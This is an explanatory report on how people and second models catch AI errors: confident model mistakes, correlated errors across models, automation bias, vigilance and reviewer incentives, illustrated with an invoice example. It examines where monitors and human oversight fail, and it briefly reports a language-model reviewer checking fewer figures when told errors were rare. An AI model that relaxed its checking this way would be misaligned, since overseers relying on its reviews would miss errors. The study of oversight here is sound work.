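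To check their test of knowledge, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times. The high-certainty errors were not just noise, since they were more likely than other errors to recur under different prompts.

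The probability cut-off for "high certainty" in these experiments was lower than the invoice company's threshold of 0.9. For one version of Mistral 7B, it was 0.5. A higher threshold would have caught some of these errors, but fewer after developers trained the model to follow instructions. The original model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors, while the instruction-trained version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors.

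The two papers tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are older and much smaller than today's leading models. Larger models also make confident errors, but tests of them do not show how many of these errors concern facts the model can recall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the results, at least four-fifths of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning lowered the corresponding error rate from 39% to 28%. GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, also made many confident errors in the test described earlier.

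Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, suggest telling the two kinds of error apart by asking the model the same question in about ten wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model has the information but uses it inconsistently, and changing the prompt may fix the error. If none does, the model probably needs outside information or more training. The result depends on the wordings tried, since another might succeed.

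They also tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing errors on two models. The detection methods were more likely to flag answers in which the model expressed doubt than answers that were confidently wrong. A company that used such a detector to build its review queue would mostly find errors in answers where the model had already expressed doubt. For confident errors that no rewording fixed, signals from inside the model were more informative than its text.

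### Paying people to search, and searching by group

Confident errors are hard to find by chance because they are a small share of auto-accepted outputs. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) paid people to find cases that a model got wrong with high confidence. The invoice company could offer its clerks a bonus for every misread invoice with a score above 0.9. A clerk who knows that one supplier prints an old balance beside the amount due would check that supplier's invoices first. This kind of search can uncover errors that nobody had thought to test for, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because people choose cases that are likely to fail.

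*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju et al., 2016) automates the choice of where to look for confident errors. Its software groups cases with similar features, then uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of tries among options of unknown value. A person labels a few cases from each group, and the algorithm then selects more from the groups where errors turn up, while still trying the others occasionally. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works or what data it was trained on.

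Suppose the company sorts its 8,000 auto-accepted invoices into ten groups by layout. As before, 2% have the misleading layout, and the model misreads 20% of those and 1% of the rest. If clerks check 200 invoices at random, they will find about three errors. If they first check ten from each group, they will probably find two errors in the misleading group and one elsewhere. If they then use the other 100 checks on the misleading group, they will find about 20 more. The company could then send every invoice with that layout to a clerk, or retrain the model.

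The search depends on groups that concentrate the errors. If the company had sorted its invoices by date, the misleading ones would be spread across all ten groups. The first round can also miss a bad group, since ten invoices from a group with a 20% error rate have an 11% chance of containing no errors. The approach has uses beyond invoices. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) applied a similar search to two models that predict which students will succeed, using data from six courses, and found that confident errors were a serious problem.

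### Checking with a second model

Sending a case to a person when a second model disagrees, as described earlier, helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

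*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose both models are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so disagreement exposes 90% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7%, and disagreement exposes 63%. With 0.6, the correlation that Shi and colleagues found between Sonnet and Gemini, it exposes only 36%. In this example, the first model would be right in half of the disagreements, which adds to the reviewers' work.

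Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing two models with more accurate ones would therefore leave fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors might go unnoticed because both models make them.

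Adding more models helps less than it would if they made errors independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. It gives about 2.2 for these nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on less than one item in the whole set.

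Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same pattern in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers could get these problems right. Disagreement could still flag some of them, because models can give different wrong answers to an open-ended question.

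Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a second model from another developer, which is a common precaution. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using probes of the models' internal activity as well as their written answers. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

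Whether a second model catches an error probably depends on what caused it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped little on questions both were able to answer correctly, so a second model should catch many of these errors. It is less likely to catch an error that both models learned from the same false statement or misleading cue.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors that two models share, even without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where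 both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

The researchers also trained a detector to take the claims that both probes accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On familiar datasets, 31% to 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Using activations from both models worked no better than using those from the better one alone. A stronger probe, trained to tell true claims from false ones, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar datasets, so improving the probe on one model helped find these errors more than checking whether a second model agreed.

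## How well do people judge the cases a model hands them?

Once an error is in the review queue, someone still has to correct it. Researchers often estimate how well people would do this by collecting answers from people and a model separately, on the same cases, and then using the person's answer wherever the system would have deferred. As Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026), this assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. That may be wrong, because a clerk who knows that the software deferred an invoice might read it more carefully, or might decide that the page is unreadable and guess. Two experiments tested what people do, and their results suggest different conclusions.

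### Deferred wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues studied what to tell a person who receives a deferred camera-trap photograph. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Participants said whether each photograph contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the notice and the prediction.

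People were right on 58.4% of the photographs with no message and 61.9% of those with only the deferral notice. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder because it suggested that the photograph was difficult. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the notice.

The harm came from wrong predictions. On photographs the model misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw one of the other messages, or no message, were right 50.6% of the time. On photographs the model judged correctly, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. People already tended to agree with the model on those photographs, so there was less room for a correct prediction to improve their accuracy.

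Predictions also influenced people more when they were unsure. Agreement with the model rose by about 12 points when participants had little confidence in their own answer, and by 4.5 points when they had more. A review queue is full of difficult cases, so reviewers will be easy to sway on many of them.

Even when people saw no prediction, they were wrong more often on the photographs that the model got wrong. They were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong. For example, an animal on the horizon is hard for both people and the model to spot. As reviewers, these participants would have caught about half of the model's errors, no better than guessing, and changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

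Bondi and colleagues doubt that the benefit of the notice will carry over to every task. The experiment also had no true baseline without AI, because participants had practised with the model's predictions before they saw any photograph without a message, and they knew that an AI was involved.

### Deferred predictions in hospital cases

Jabbour and colleagues did include cases with no AI. They asked 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to judge written cases adapted from the records of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions in every case.

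Each clinician first judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that predicted how likely each cause was. About half of the clinicians, picked at random, saw all of its predictions. For the others, the system replaced only the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you." The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
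|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments missed, where the patient needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given, where the patient did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their original level. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as if they had seen the wrong predictions. The difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, while the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant. A simulation would have kept the rate of missed treatments at 31%. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may do these patients more harm than an unneeded one.

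The paper offers two explanations. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the ones the system had withheld. The form asked clinicians to rate the likelihood of all three conditions, so they did not just skip the withheld ones. Requiring an answer to every question is therefore not enough to prevent this mistake.

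Experience with similar tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

Jabbour and colleagues think their results differ from the wildlife study because of the number of questions in each case. Each photograph involved one question, so a deferral left no other predictions on the screen. In the hospital cases, a deferral left the clinician with the model's answers to only some of the questions. The invoice company could create either situation by sending a clerk a whole invoice to read, or a form on which the software has filled in eight fields and left two blank. The form would be closer to the hospital cases, and the clerk might wrongly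 conclude that an invoice has no discount because the software did not show one. The two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and baselines, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

The hospital experiment also used a deferral rule that no company could have, because the researchers built it from the patients' known diagnoses. It withheld every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the predictions it withheld were right. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences it deferred, and more than half of its errors never reached a person. If a rule of that quality had chosen which predictions to withhold, clinicians would have seen about half of the wrong ones. With 50% accuracy when they saw a wrong prediction and 55% when it was withheld, they would have been right on about 52% of these cases, so deferral would have recovered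 little of the 12 points lost to wrong predictions. It would also have hidden many right predictions that might have helped.

### Automation bias

The drop from 62% to 50% when clinicians saw wrong predictions is an example of automation bias. Its two forms are *omission errors*, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and *commission errors*, where the person acts on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

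To measure automation bias, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered alone, because someone who agrees with a model's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without help. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with its help. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, a catch rate of 22%, and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93.

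The low catch rate came mostly from cases that were hard for everyone, rather than from automation bias. In 81 of the 93 misses, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 diagnoses had gone from right to wrong. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong on at least 68% of the 120 diagnoses, compared with 11% to 18% of all diagnoses, based on the published counts. But at most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right, so wrong advice still made the pathologists miss at least three in ten of the errors they could have caught. The 120 diagnoses cover only about 15 cases, each seen by eight pathologists.

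Advice can also move a person's answer part of the way towards the suggested one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

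In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched sides to agree with it. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 of 560. But many of the 560 estimates could not have produced this mistake, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When the expert was right and the AI was wrong, the expert must have switched more often than that.

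The AI nevertheless brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. To see how estimates can improve while some decisions get worse, suppose that a person's final estimate is a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate.

The weight *w* runs from 0, where the person ignores the AI, to 1, where the person accepts its number completely. In the researchers' statistical model, *w* was about 0.44. An expert who would have said 20% and sees the AI's 40% therefore ends up at about 29%, which is less than halfway to the AI's number but still over the 25% line. Psychologists call this pull towards a number *anchoring*.

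The experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 wrong switches with the countdown and 19 without, but their mean error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. Every expert did the unaided round first, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between one person's two estimates of the same image.

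People may also defer to any answer already on the page, whoever produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates this from deference to AI. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with each of its five answers marked right or wrong, so the teachers could work out that the grade was unfair. In one version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had, then measured how far each teacher's revised grade was from the fair one.

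According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, this distance was 22% larger for grades with the AI label when the original grade was too harsh, but the label made no significant difference when the grade was too generous. The teachers saw identical work in both cases, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the first result. The comparison also suggests that a catch rate for one kind of error may not apply to another, even for the same reviewers and task.

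### Help from the model

A system can give reviewers reasons, sources or a partly finished solution rather than a bare answer. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help on the safety-related tasks described earlier. In the first, Claude Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without the model's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

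People corrected fewer of the models' errors with either form of help than without it. Committees of three raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, but on only 20.6% with Sonnet's list. For Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items that the models got right, the committees improved by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 points with the divided tasks. These gains roughly offset the lost corrections, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the divided tasks.

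The loss could be serious on safety tasks. Without help, the committees recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot. They recognised 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the divided tasks.

Offering alternatives did little to stop people from accepting a wrong answer. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but the list also contained the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of spotting lies and 16% on a test about conversations. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not just following its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason. When tasks were divided between people and a model, people often had little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and raters mostly checked its work.

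Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the changes. The errors also come from a separate test of the models, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the models' answers in that test. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web during the test but not while helping people.

Jain and colleagues found that raters did not make fewer corrections when they saw an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations from sources without its reasoning or verdict. They ran ten versions of their fact-checking task at the same time, with different raters in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. On the sentences that the AI had deferred, single raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing only search results and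 quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help raised it by more than chance could explain.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters much more accurate where the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly less accurate where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group, who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, did about as well as people with no help and may have ignored both arguments.

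The changes in accuracy from these studies are enough to calculate when a model's help makes people more accurate overall. If the help lowers their accuracy by *a* percentage points where the model is wrong and raises it by *b* points where the model is right, their overall accuracy improves only if the model is right on more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the cases they see.

| Help | Change where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Model accuracy needed for a net gain |
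|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction (Bondi and colleagues) | −8.7 | +5.1 | 63% |
| A list of candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | −16.1 | +7.3 | 69% |
| A task divided into parts (Shi and colleagues) | −14.4 | +11.5 | 56% |
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +2.5 (could be chance) | +8.0 | Any |

This explains Shi and colleagues' mixed results. Sonnet was right on 65% of the items, below the 69% needed for its list, so accuracy fell. Gemini was right on 63%, above the 56% needed, so accuracy rose.

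A better confidence score puts more of the model's errors in the queue, so showing reviewers the model's answers becomes more harmful. In the steel factory's queue, more than 99% of the classifications were right, so inspectors would probably benefit from seeing them. In the orthopaedic queue, the model's category was right for only about 38% of the deferred notes, so doctors would probably do better without seeing it. Both predictions are rough, because people may change how much they rely on a model once they notice how often it is wrong.

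The benefit of evidence faded as the raters gained practice. The 91.3% accuracy reported earlier for the combined system came from a follow-up in which 264 people saw the AI's evidence. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the gain over unaided raters may have come from practice. In a later round, individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the deferred sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A company's permanent clerks are more like these practised raters than like the newcomers.

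### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. They can revise it afterwards, but they have first looked at the case for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that *cognitive forcing* techniques like this one can reduce overreliance on AI.

Human oversight failed in a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten,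 five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired the sounds with pictures of sound waves from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers expected this group to catch more of the AI's errors, but it did no better over the whole trial. On the last ten recordings it got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

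The initial answers of the participants who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, and once the AI became unreliable, they were better than the final answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Confidence in the initial answers had fallen by the third set of recordings, while trust in the AI had clearly fallen only by the fourth. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

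An AI is rarely wrong ten times in a row, and everyone in the trial got the recordings in the same order. But the middle part of the trial resembles a review queue, because the AI was right on 50% to 60% of those recordings, close to the 60.5% for the sentences that Jain and colleagues routed to people. Judging first had no clear benefit there either.

A company could still ask for the first judgement and use it differently. In the trial, the person's final answer replaced the initial one, so the independent judgement was lost whenever someone deferred to the model. A clerk could type the amount from the invoice without seeing the model's reading, and the software could compare the two. The company would pay if they matched and have a second clerk look at the page if they differed. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement, and it would take more time than approving a number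 already on the screen.

Evidence on whether training and experience help is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, but experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. Flawed recommendations can still lower accuracy among people who have been taught about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians trained in AI. Those who saw error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%.

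The screen's design is easier to change. If people correct fewer errors when a correction takes more work, a form with a large "approve" button and a slow procedure for changes will lower the catch rate. Strict time limits per case may make the remaining mistakes larger, as they did for the tumour estimates.

### Needless overriding

People also reject correct advice. On the first ten heart recordings, the AI was right on nine, but the participants who had its advice were right on only 81%, an average of 1.9 errors each. At most one of those errors could have been on the recording the AI got wrong, so participants must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers on average.

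The lung study contains a larger example. Its counts imply that the pathologists gave 460 wrong final diagnoses with the AI's help, including 366 in which they rejected a correct prediction. Accepting every prediction would have avoided those 366 errors but added the 26 AI errors they corrected, for a total of 120 wrong diagnoses. The AI did help them, since it led to 477 changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. These were ordinary cases, on which the AI was right almost 98% of the time, but the pathologists could not know in advance whether it was right about any one of them.

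*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight. The economists attribute this mainly to overconfidence, as people overestimated how precise their own information was. The same people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A reviewer can therefore check too little and still give the AI's answer too little weight.

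Remedies for automation bias can make needless overriding worse. Hiding the model's answer, for example, keeps its mistakes from swaying people, but they can still make mistakes of their own. The effect on total errors depends on how many of the model's answers in the queue are right. The invoice clerks receive 1,600 right readings and 400 wrong ones each day, so raising their catch rate by one percentage point removes four errors, while raising their rate of wrong overrides by one point adds 16. If they rejected a tenth of the right readings, as the heart-sound participants did, they would add 160 errors a day, offsetting more than half of their 300 corrections.

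Reading a printed amount is easier than hearing a heart murmur, so the clerks' actual rate of wrong overrides, 1.25%, is more plausible. If that rate rose, a second clerk could check only the readings the first clerk had changed. At present that would be 320 invoices a day, made up of 300 corrections and 20 wrong overrides. The second check would not catch the 100 errors the first clerk had approved.

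## Does attention fade when errors are rare or the queue is long?

Three things can make a clerk's attention lapse and lower the catch rate. The clerk may have been reading for too long (the vigilance decrement). Wrong amounts may turn up so seldom that the clerk stops expecting them (the low-prevalence effect). Or the clerk may decide that the model is right so often that checking it isn't worth the effort. These causes call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one problem. A break may help a tired clerk, for example, but it doesn't make errors any more common.

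### Time on task

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines as their shifts went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this decline in experiments published in 1948. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for up to two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened about 12 times in half an hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. They missed more jumps after the first 30 minutes. *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review of the research since then, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's tests, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

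Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the observer wants before reporting a target. Some early experiments found lower sensitivity, and others a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate add that people may simply stop looking for a while. The difference matters for a review queue because a clerk with a stricter criterion corrects fewer errors but also makes fewer wrong overrides.

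The jumps in Mackworth's test were over in a moment, but an invoice stays on the screen until the clerk has finished with it. Someone watching an AI agent work in real time is closer to Mackworth's observers, while an invoice clerk is more like an expert reading mammograms. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks. The experts' cancer detection did not fall significantly even when they read as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break, which took most of them more than two hours. Over the same stretch, the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55.

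An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a decline. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists detected 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. The English estimate works out to a similar decline, with about 4% lower odds of detecting a cancer after 100 cases and 8% after 200. The 95% confidence interval for 200 cases runs from 21% lower to 3% higher, so a modest decline is still possible. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts in both countries became stricter about what they flagged rather than less able to see cancer.

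*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies with medical images and found that detection also declined over time in some but not in others. All six used image sets with extra abnormal cases, so they resemble a queue of doubtful outputs, but the participants knew that a miss would harm no patient.

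Time pressure may matter more than session length. In an airport experiment that the English researchers describe, screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, but detection fell over time when the bags came quickly. If the invoice company has five clerks working eight hours each, they have 72 seconds for each of the 2,000 invoices in their queue. If a new layout doubled the queue, they would have 36 seconds. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

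### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Targets are also rare in their real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

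*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, decide faster that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people also get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too soon. A clerk who approves an invoice out of habit may notice the mistake a second later, so the software should let clerks undo an approval.

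### The share of errors in the queue

Routing makes errors more common in the cases people read. The table compares the invoice queue with other sets the clerks might read. The last row assumes a better model that misreads 100 invoices a day instead of 500, with four-fifths of its errors still in the queue.

| What the clerks read | Invoices | Wrong readings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review queue | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
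| Every invoice | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Auto-accepted invoices | 8,000 | 100 | 1.25% |
| Review queue with a better model | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

Errors are 16 times as common in the queue as among the auto-accepted invoices, so a clerk should find it easier to keep them in mind when reviewing the queue. Error rates vary even more between real queues. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that Jain and colleagues routed to people, but on only 0.8% of the images in the steel factory's queue. Inspectors at the factory would face the error rate that quadrupled misses in the 2005 experiment.

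Some of the low-prevalence effect is a sensible response to rare errors. If the clerks read all 8,000 auto-accepted invoices exactly as they read the queue, they would correct 75 of the 100 errors but also change 99 of the 7,900 right readings (1.25%) to wrong ones, leaving the company worse off than before. A clerk who expects few errors should therefore want stronger evidence before changing anything. In the standard signal detection model, a clerk with the same sensitivity who adjusted fully to the lower share of errors would correct only 36 of the 100 and make about four wrong overrides.

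This is good for the invoices but bad for a random audit, which is supposed to measure the error rate. Auditors who behaved this way would report about 40 errors in 8,000 invoices, or 0.5%, when the true figure is 1.25%. It is also bad wherever a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in screening for cancer or bombs.

A better model still helps, even if it makes the clerks less alert. With the original model, 200 misreadings go uncorrected each day. The better model makes only 100, so fewer would remain even if the clerks caught none of them. But the company should reconsider the size of its queue. If the clerks caught half of the 80 errors in a queue of 2,000 invoices, 60 of the 100 errors would remain. If the company sent only the 400 least certain invoices, which contain 60 errors, and the clerks caught 75% of those, 55 would remain, and the clerks would read only a fifth as many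 invoices.

### Less effort when the model is usually right

Reviewers may choose to check less even when they are not tired and errors do not surprise them. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, for an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to receive either no AI advice or advice from one of three systems, and told those who received advice how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows results for the other 32, adjusted for differences among the recruiters.

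| AI advice | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The accuracy figures in this experiment don't show that better AI makes people perform worse, though people often cite the experiment as proof. The gap between recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the better AI was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did score higher on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but only at the edge of statistical significance.

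The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one, but those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So the weaker AI made people work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than usual.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all of the better AI's advice. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, since the two groups' instructions differed only in phrases such as "very well" instead of "well" and in the stated accuracy. The experiment provides little evidence about rare errors, because even the better AI was wrong on 15% of the applications. Accuracy was no lower in the second half of the 32 applications than in the first, with or without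 AI advice. This is some evidence about the effect of time on task, although the whole job took only about an hour.

Other evidence, such as the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that people do adjust their effort to the AI. Lijo (2026) found a similar pattern in *Counting the Bandages*, where a language model reviewer checked fewer figures after being told that errors were rarer than they were.

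### What it costs to keep people checking

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that reliable AI makes attentive reviewers more expensive, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument. An employer can't see how carefully someone checks, so it has to reward results. But when the AI is nearly always right, someone who approves everything gets nearly the same results as someone who checks.

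For example, suppose that checking an invoice properly costs a clerk effort worth 20 cents and catches 75% of errors, while approving it unread catches none. The company pays a bonus *B* for every invoice that ends up right. If a share *e* of the model's readings are wrong, checking raises the clerk's chance of the bonus by 0.75*e*. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the clerk only if

0.75 × *e* × *B* ≥ $0.20.

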